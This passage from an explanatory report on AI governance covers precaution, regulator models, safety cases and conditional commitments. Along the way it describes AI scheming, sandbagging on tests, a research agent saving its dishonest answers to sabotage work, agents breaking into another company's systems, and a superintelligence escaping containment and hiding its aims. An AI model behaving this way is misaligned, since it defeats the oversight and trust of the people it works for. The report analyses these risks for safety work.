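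A more moderate rule would match the precaution to the risk, but then someone has to estimate the risk. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes this objection in a debate about whether AI systems could suffer. A ban on every AI system that might be conscious avoids that estimate, but people also disagree about which systems might be conscious. Some confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models and others don't. A rule to halt "if catastrophe is possible" would cause a similar dispute about whether catastrophe is possible.

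In 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) say the letter looks premature in hindsight, since stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a lot from them. But this is weak evidence against the letter's reasoning, because a precaution against a disaster that has a 10% chance of happening will turn out to have been unnecessary nine times out of ten.

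Much of the disagreement is about whether developers would learn anything by waiting. If researchers can discover the dangers of a future system by studying present ones, a pause may be very valuable. If the dangers appear only when people build and use the new system, as in Collingridge's dilemma, then a developer who halts for a year loses one unit in the example and faces the same decision afterward. The case for precaution is strongest when the measure gives up little and can be reversed. In the payoff table, staged release gives up 3 units if the future is benign and saves 45 if it is harmful, so one can reasonably prefer it without knowing p exactly.

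### Applications to AI policy in 2025 and 2026

Few people have applied these methods to AI policy with an actual model. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends robust decision making for AI governance, and its author knew of nobody using it for this purpose. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) likewise calls simulation one of the most underused tools in the field. One practical difficulty is that rivals keep their progress secret, so a warning sign may appear only when it is too late to prepare.

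Other work gives similar advice without calculations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that planners use forecasts to build a range of scenarios, including inconvenient ones, rather than optimise for a single predicted date. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) urges the United States to prevent strategic disasters and keep its options open whatever course advanced AI takes.

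Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't reverse earlier scaling. The firm gains more than society if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is harmful, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can advance in each period and adjusting the cap as it learns more. If the firm chooses to go slower than the cap, it has probably learned something worrying. Since the firm is keener on the technology than society is, society also benefits from the delay.

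The proof holds however the firm learns, so the regulator doesn't have to understand the firm's private research. But the regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is good to calculate the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and how to enforce them.

**A risk ceiling with a deadline.** In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to development without knowing how productive safety research will be. In his scenario, AI development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows up to 12 months of delay. Without further safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If they use all the available computing power,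 each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, these halvings alone take longer than the 30 months available, and no policy can keep both promises. He describes a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least about 21% above this minimum. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops the system at the original pace, which takes a smaller share of its computers because it has more of them by then. At the lowest productivity for which this policy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

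The regulator needs a lower limit on productivity, not a probability for each level, but nobody has measured that limit. The 75% is also an assumption, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

**Minimax regret.** A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), uses minimax regret to choose how a developer should divide its computing power among customers, safety research and making AI more capable. The regulator has to fix the shares before it knows which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. Under any of the ten descriptions in which safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the chosen rule leaves the chance of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best candidate rule for that description would.

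The regret is much larger when safety research also speeds up AI development, reaching 5.9 points in one version of the model. In that version, a regulator would gain more from learning about this side effect than from learning whether safety research is weak. Gan tested only a limited set of rules, so another rule might do better.

A rule with small regret can still be very dangerous. In one of Gan's 13 cases, the danger continues after the AI system reaches its final level of ability. In that case, the chosen rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, even though it is almost as good as the best rule he tested within the same budget.

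## Safety cases and conditional commitments for systems still to be trained

A safety case is a written argument that lets other people examine and challenge a developer's decision about whether to train a new AI model. Much of the evidence for that argument is missing if the model doesn't exist yet. The developer can then make a conditional commitment, a promise to take a specific precaution if a stated condition is met. The condition is usually that tests show the model has a certain capability.

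### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this AI agent will not steal money from the bank that uses it". An argument divides the top claim into smaller claims and explains why the top claim must be true if all the smaller ones are. The writers keep dividing claims until they can support each one directly with evidence.

For the bank, one smaller claim might be that the agent can't move money without a clerk's approval. The evidence could be the access settings and a report from testers who tried to get around them. Another claim might be that clerks notice fraudulent requests, and the evidence could be a trial in which they caught 290 of 300 fakes.

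A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons that would break a step if true. For example, the agent might split one large theft into a thousand small requests that no clerk would look at closely. The bank can answer by setting a daily limit, collecting evidence about small requests or narrowing the top claim to large thefts. Otherwise, it has to record the defeater as a remaining doubt.

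Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings now use them too (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In its 2024 sketches of possible safety cases for AI, Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It wanted instead a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

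### How Assurance 2.0 handles uncertainty

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and judging safety cases, in 2021. Reviewers first check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, then search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and finally judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

To weigh evidence, the method draws on confirmation theory, the study of how strongly an observation supports a claim. One common measure compares how likely the evidence E is if the claim C is true and if it is false:

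support = log( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) )

Suppose a model passes a test for deception that an honest model would pass 99% of the time. If a deceptive model would pass only 10% of the time, the result raises the estimated probability that the model is honest from 50% to 91%. If a deceptive model can recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 52%.

Doubts about the evidence for smaller claims also add to doubt about the top claim. If the top claim follows from four smaller claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the top claim has at most a 20% chance of being false. A developer who wants to limit that chance to one in a million therefore needs an average limit of one in four million for each smaller claim. A safety case can also include separate arguments for the same claim, so that the claim depends less on any one set of assumptions.

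### A coding agent for a robot maker

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) extends Assurance 2.0 to address the concern that people might approve safety cases they don't understand, especially if an AI system wrote them. In this version, the decision-maker must show that they can explain the case, challenge it and predict how it would change with new facts. The case's writers must also list its "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that aren't literally true but are true enough to be useful, like a frictionless surface in physics.

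Four people spent 12 weeks trying the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team considered the danger that the agent might scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own goals.

Google DeepMind had already published a case that scheming by its models could not lead to severe harm, and the team hoped to reuse it as part of RobotCorp's safety case. But Google DeepMind's case covered only use inside Google, under Google's own oversight. An earlier review had also interpreted "severe harm" as more than $1 billion in losses, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

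The team could not make a case for the original plan, so it limited the agent to product development and added controls to the company's software checks. It then postponed the decision on deployment and chose to pay for better controls and collect evidence first. When the team compared its case with a British report on disloyal employees, it noticed that it had overlooked the possibility that the AI might influence RobotCorp's staff.

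The method was therefore good at finding gaps. The trial is much weaker evidence that a completed case would be correct, because the company was imaginary, the team had little evidence about the new controls, and nobody took the tests of understanding. One participant also worried that the company might postpone deployment forever. If the agent can hide its abilities during tests, more testing may never settle whether to deploy it.

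### A case about a superintelligence

The same team also applied the method to a system that doesn't exist. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone, and they propose a treaty against building one. Barrett and colleagues rewrote the argument as a case for danger. Its top claim is that a superintelligence built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe for civilisation, and it depends on four subclaims:

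1. **Reachable.** Developers can get to superintelligence with current techniques, because more computing power and data keep making AI more capable.
2. **Unaligned.** Training doesn't produce a system whose goals are compatible with human survival, and nobody can inspect those goals.
3. **Overpowers.** Such a system would escape containment and gain a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. **Irreversible.** Its first lethal failure would be final, and it would hide its aims until then.

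The top claim depends on all four supporting claims. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 41%. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The case for the treaty depends on two further claims, that it is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must sign it now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book's arguments for these are much less developed.

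The method requires a description of the system and its surroundings. Barrett and colleagues thought they could describe current AI systems and international politics reasonably well, but not a future superintelligence or the world it would operate in. So they had to write about a general category of systems, and much of their evidence came from theories and analogies. For example, researchers had trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end anyway. The experiments show that an agent can learn a different goal from the intended one, but people dispute how far this applies to language models, let alone to a superintelligence.

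The team also looked for felicitous falsehoods, which are assumptions that are useful though not strictly true. It accepted the extrapolation that AI improves with computing power and data, but noted that this might stop being true before superintelligence. It also accepted treating AI trained by reinforcement learning as power-seeking. It accepted this too readily, because a reward can change a network without becoming the network's goal.

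Barrett and colleagues suspected that nobody could dismiss all the significant defeaters, so a final assessment of the remaining doubt would probably be impossible. Since this is a case for danger, the unanswered defeaters are reasons to think the catastrophe isn't certain, but they don't show that a superintelligence would be safe. Someone who argued for its safety would have to describe the same unknown system and rely on the same kinds of evidence.

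The study relates the strength of a case to how well people can observe and test the system:

| System | Main evidence | What reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and tests can cover its behaviour | Measurements | The answer itself |
| Exists, but is too complex to test fully | Tests, and experience with similar systems | Part of the answer |
| A known kind, not yet built | Predecessors, components and mature theory | The argument, against precedent and theory |
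| Unlike anything before it | Analogies, history and disputed theory | Only the quality of the reasoning |

An unbuilt reactor of a familiar type belongs in the third row, and regulators regularly license such designs. The superintelligence belongs in the fourth row. Barrett and colleagues recommend moving systems up to the second row through step-by-step development or gradual deployment, which produces evidence about the system itself. But if the fourth subclaim is true, the early steps may give no useful warning.

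### Premises that nobody knows how to satisfy

A safety case for a future system can also include premises that researchers have yet to make true. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving wrote one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent may know more than its supervisors, so they can't rely on checking its answers.

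The sketch relies on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner. The hope is that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one, so honesty becomes the best strategy. The case has four main claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while the company uses it.
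4. The company's work can tolerate some dishonest answers.

Nobody can yet establish all of these claims. The first fails if the agent deliberately avoids some strategies in training, because training can't reward a strategy the agent never tries. The second fails if a dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw. Buhl and her co-authors present these failures as research problems that would make the case convincing if solved.

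The word "mostly" in the second claim makes the fourth claim harder to satisfy. Suppose the agent gives 1,000 answers, of which at most 1% are dishonest on average, and sabotage requires 50 dishonest answers. If the dishonest answers occur independently, the chance of 50 or more is practically zero. But an agent that wants to sabotage the work could save its dishonest answers for one project. The 1% average then guarantees only that the chance of 50 or more is at most 20%.

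Researchers can use a sketch like this to see which results they need, but it gives no assurance about any system today. It could apply to a model of any size trained through debate. A model trained another way would need a different case.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not enough of the method behind it. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs for deployment, arguing that the finished model is safe because tests haven't found a serious problem.

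An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made many decisions during its development to prevent failures, and tests are only one part of the safety case. For AI, such decisions could include changing the training to limit what a model learns about weapons. Before anyone builds a new architecture, managers could also consider whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case without this history can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision someone has already made.

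They also criticise how some safety cases are put together. One example uses test results alone to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. It gives no argument for why those results establish the claim, so a reviewer can't see which assumptions to challenge.

AI researchers have paid some attention to development. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts design and training as development. Feakins and colleagues accept that some work mentions these stages but find too little detail. Their comparison with engines also supports their proposal less than they suggest. Engineers know which design decisions make an engine safer, whereas AI developers often don't know what a change in training will do. A record of careful decisions is good evidence only if there is reason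 to believe the decisions worked.

The criticism is still right about systems that nobody has trained, since there is no finished model to test.

### OpenAI's cases for training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. That September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

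There is good reason to doubt a safety case written before training, because a model can acquire new abilities during the run, unlike an aircraft during assembly. The case has to allow for behaviour that no earlier model showed.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognises that it is being tested, and stop training if set limits are passed, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Unlike most of the cases that Feakins and colleagues criticise, these guidelines cover only training, not deployment.

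OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers both safety cases and conditional commitments. It divides a model's life into research in closed environments, use by OpenAI's staff and release to customers. The model needs to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. As the model gains more access, the safety case depends more on evidence about its behaviour.

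This order suits a new model because the safety case for the first stage requires little knowledge of what the model will do. But the containment has to hold against a model that may be more capable than any that has tested it. OpenAI has its strongest existing models try to escape, but their failure is only indirect evidence that a stronger model would also fail.

Outsiders will check part of the argument. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

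- Training didn't reward the models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out such subversion.
- The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can look for evidence against each of these claims because the models already exist. Only the first and last are much help in assessing a model still to be trained, and only if the developer uses similar rewards and the new model's reasoning stays readable.

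### Promises that depend on a measurement

A developer can make a conditional commitment without predicting what the next model will be like. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

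The promise has this form:

measured capability ≥ threshold ⇒ the developer takes the precaution

A threshold on what a system can do, such as break into well-defended computers, applies to any architecture, including those nobody has invented yet. A limit on the computing power used in training is less durable. If better algorithms keep halving the power needed for a given result every eight months, then after two years a fixed limit will permit a model that would have needed eight times the limit when it was set.

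In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it acted without waiting to be certain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company put its strictest controls on Astra and kept a significant number of training and evaluation jobs on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models. But the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, so we can't tell from this episode how much OpenAI would have done because of the threshold alone.

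A conditional commitment is a guarantee about the developer's behaviour. To conclude that a dangerous model will do no harm, one must also assume that the measurement detects the danger, the developer keeps the promise and the precaution works. If each assumption has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 73% if they are independent, and at least 70% even if they are not.

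### Perplexity as a limit

Capability thresholds usually depend on tests of particular skills, and a new model may have a skill that nobody thought to test. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by a more general measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds based on perplexity and other tests.

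To calculate perplexity, one gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so it is about as uncertain as if it had to choose each token from 2.83 equally likely ones. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

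The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of the figures that Pachocki published. The perplexities in this table assume natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics |
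| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | More new abilities, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

Perplexity could be useful for setting limits on models that don't exist yet because it tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power. A developer can therefore often predict it before a training run and decide in advance not to cross a limit. The abilities a model will have at a given perplexity are much harder to predict. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of perplexity.

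He also lists four weaknesses of the measure, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces.

**Laboratories can't easily compare their figures.** They use different texts and may divide the same text into different tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln p over its tokens is 1,000 for both. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 1.25. Developers can correct for this by measuring per character, but they would still have to agree on the passage.

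Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It can't show whether a model is able to break into a computer or willing to deceive its owner.

A limit on perplexity misses improvements made after the first stage of training. Reasoning in steps makes a model far more capable without reducing its perplexity, so a developer could use reinforcement learning to produce a much more dangerous system while staying within the limit.

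Text is partly unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a minimum above zero, but nobody knows what it is. Going from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only an eighth if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so equal reductions in log-perplexity won't be equally safe.

A limit on perplexity also depends more on a system's design than a test of hacking does, because it applies only to systems that give probabilities for the next piece of text. Future AI might not do this. Altman and Brockman want the standards to allow for different technical approaches, and the "other tests" in their proposal would have to cover such systems.

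Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said the companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. Using it this way is probably best, since a general measure can reveal a change even when nobody knows which new skill to test for.

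### When the measurement fails

If a dangerous model scores below the threshold, the developer can keep its promise without taking any precautions. Random measurement errors are fairly easy to allow for. If the limit on log-perplexity is 0.70 and the measurement can be wrong by 0.02, the developer can stop at 0.72. A similar margin can cover the growth in a model's abilities between tests.

A margin doesn't help much if the model can influence the result. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, and the developer wouldn't know how far its score fell below its true ability. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and current methods of auditing their alignment to become less effective. He wants the first common limit to stay in place until developers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's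 reasoning. Altman and Brockman also want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitoring, which makes sense because every later measurement depends on monitoring.

PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. Without these, a developer can't violate the proposal, so it doesn't yet guarantee anything about any model.

### When the promise changes

The developer who makes a conditional commitment can usually also change it. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anyone who had relied on that pause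 when judging a model still to be trained could no longer do so, even though the model itself had not changed.

A company can also deliver less than it promised. In September 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of that pledge. He says they may be a first step towards it.

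A company can have reasonable grounds for changing a commitment. It set the thresholds before it knew much about the models, and if it pauses alone, it may give the lead to a less careful competitor. A company can also be cautious without a binding promise. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

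A company has the strongest motive to change a conditional promise when the condition is about to be met, because until then the promise requires little of the company. Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model crosses a threshold, tests nine models that stay below it, and abandons the promise when the tenth crosses it. Before the tenth test, the developer would have had a record of keeping its promise, but none of those nine models required a pause. Such a record is therefore weak evidence that a developer would pause.

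Common standards would reduce this pressure, since competitors would have to stop at the same point. Altman and Brockman propose them partly for that reason, but leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can also reject their own advisory group's safety recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. An outside body that could run the measurement itself and stop a training run would make the promise much harder to abandon, but it would still need a measurement that works on the next model.
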